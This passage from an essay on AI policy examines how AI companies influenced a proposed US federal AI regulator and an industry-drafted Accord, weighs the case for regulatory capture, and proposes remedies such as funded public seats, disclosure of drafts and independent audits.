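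White House officials briefed Trump and several developers on a version of the plan in mid-August, according to Zhang (张) in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The new body would have tested models before release. Sacks preferred voluntary ratings like those of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, and compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would wait in line.

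Zuckerberg raised concerns about Trump's AI regulator plan in a phone call with him during the week of August 17. Some headlines said Zuckerberg called Trump, but The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reported that Trump placed the call. According to the article, Zuckerberg urged Trump to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach and did not ask him to drop the plan. If that is right, Zuckerberg was preparing for a regulator he might not be able to prevent. Appointees can shape a regulator's decisions for years even if its rules stay the same.

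Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, saw the August dispute as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. The May order does not fit this pattern because it was voluntary from the start. Calling both options industry-run also hides a large difference between them, because a federal agency can reject FINRA's rules but not film ratings.

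In September Zuckerberg produced an alternative. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the Accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Stan, and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

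Five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar account and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The process took little more than a week and included no public draft or call for comments.

Industry action is easier to prove for the Accord than for the order, because the head of one signing company reportedly wrote the first draft. Whether the policy moved away from the public interest depends on what it is compared with. The Accord added some protection, because the promise to hire an outside auditor was new. A regulator that tested every advanced model before release would have offered much more, if it had competent staff and was independent of the companies.

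The reports do not show that the Accord replaced the August plan. Trump might never have approved a regulator, and he could still create one. The drafts would be better evidence than these reports. The argument for regulatory capture would be strong if officials had asked for a power to stop dangerous releases and the executives had removed it. But if Zuckerberg's first draft had no auditor and officials added one, the government improved the text.

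A company can also properly draft its own promise. The risk will increase if Congress turns the Accord into law, because lawmakers may start from Zuckerberg's choices. They would then need to consult the people who had no part in the September draft.

### When companies disagree

Capture is easier when an industry wants the same thing. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that apparent industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. AI companies have not had such a consensus on several of the main decisions:

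| Decision | Supported more oversight | Resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| The May draft order | Anthropic and OpenAI | Musk and Zuckerberg |
| A national regulator | Hassabis; Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke favorably of the idea | Zuckerberg had concerns; Musk backed film-style ratings, according to Sacks |
| Election spending | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman |

Executives do not always speak for their companies, and none of the leading developers had announced an official position on the national regulator by early September. OpenAI's position on regulation is particularly unclear. It supported the May order, and Semafor reported that it was promoting state regulation with the White House's approval, but its president funded a group that opposes many state laws. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

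When companies disagree, officials can check one company's claims against another's. If Meta argues that a 90-day review is unworkable, officials can ask why Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to accept it. They can't do this if every developer gives the same answer through one trade association.

But one side of a divided industry can still capture a policy. In May, the opponents stopped the signing even though two leading developers supported it. Companies that want stricter rules can also capture policy, as Stigler warned. Sacks has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller companies. Testing requirements could hurt them if only the largest developers could afford to comply, though a rule limited to the most advanced models would spare most small companies. Sacks himself has invested in technology companies, and Wei and colleagues caution that people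 in the industry may accuse others of capture when it serves their own interests.

The companies also tend to set aside their differences when they share an interest. All six signers of the Accord accepted terms that let each developer choose its own auditor and keep the findings private.

### Do only developers know enough?

Defenders of industry influence usually argue that only the industry understands the technology well enough to write workable standards. Developers know how their unreleased models behave, which safeguards have failed and how much a test costs. A committee without them could easily require a test that is impossible to run or that any model would pass. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

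The defense is much weaker for knowledge that outsiders already have. Universities supply more published research to agencies than companies do, and nonprofit evaluators design some of the best tests of dangerous capabilities. Government testers also see models before release, so they could help write standards without relying entirely on a company's account. Developers have some of their advantage only because they choose not to publish what they know.

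Technical knowledge also cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. A developer's engineers may be best placed to estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid, but they have no special authority to decide whether a chance of one in 10,000 is low enough. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where the companies have better data and officials feel that they are losing. Officials who separate the size of a risk from whether it is acceptable can take the engineers' estimate seriously and still reject the limit their employer prefers.

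### Remedies

**Funded seats for the public.** Consumer groups, unions and small research organizations could sit on standards committees if somebody paid for their time. If one expert costs $250,000 a year, including travel, ten experts working on a three-year standard would cost $7.5 million, less than a tenth of what Leading the Future had in commitments at its launch. The money should come from the government, or from a common fund that companies pay into but do not control, because a group that depends on one developer's grant may hesitate to oppose that developer.

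Extra participants would slow the work, but they would help most at the beginning, when a committee decides which risks to cover. One European interviewee considered this stage potentially the most important, and large companies are the most likely to be involved in it.

**Disclosure of drafts and contacts.** The White House could publish the draft of an order that it shows to companies alongside the final version, with a list of the outsiders who asked for changes. For the May order, this would have shown who wanted 14 days and what reasons they gave. Presidents have some legal protection for private advice, so Congress might not be able to force this disclosure. Companies can release their own proposals at any time, and the Accord's signers could still do so.

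Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence. People can still have sensitive conversations privately, over dinner for example, and publishing a draft helps only if someone has the time and expertise to review it. Officials may also speak less frankly if they expect every early idea to become public.

Each developer could pay a fee into a common fund for independent audits, and a public body could assign the auditors and set the minimum scope. Auditors would then have no reason to please a developer to win next year's contract. The system would still require access to models, strong security, and rules against auditors moving straight into jobs at companies they had examined.

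FINRA's example suggests that industry funding is compatible with public oversight, as long as a government agency can reject weak rules. But the agency needs enough of its own experts to recognize them. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government, including by fully funding NIST, and reviewing the people it hires more carefully for conflicts of interest. Better pay and longer careers in public service would also help, since officials who expect to stay have less reason to think about a job at an AI developer.
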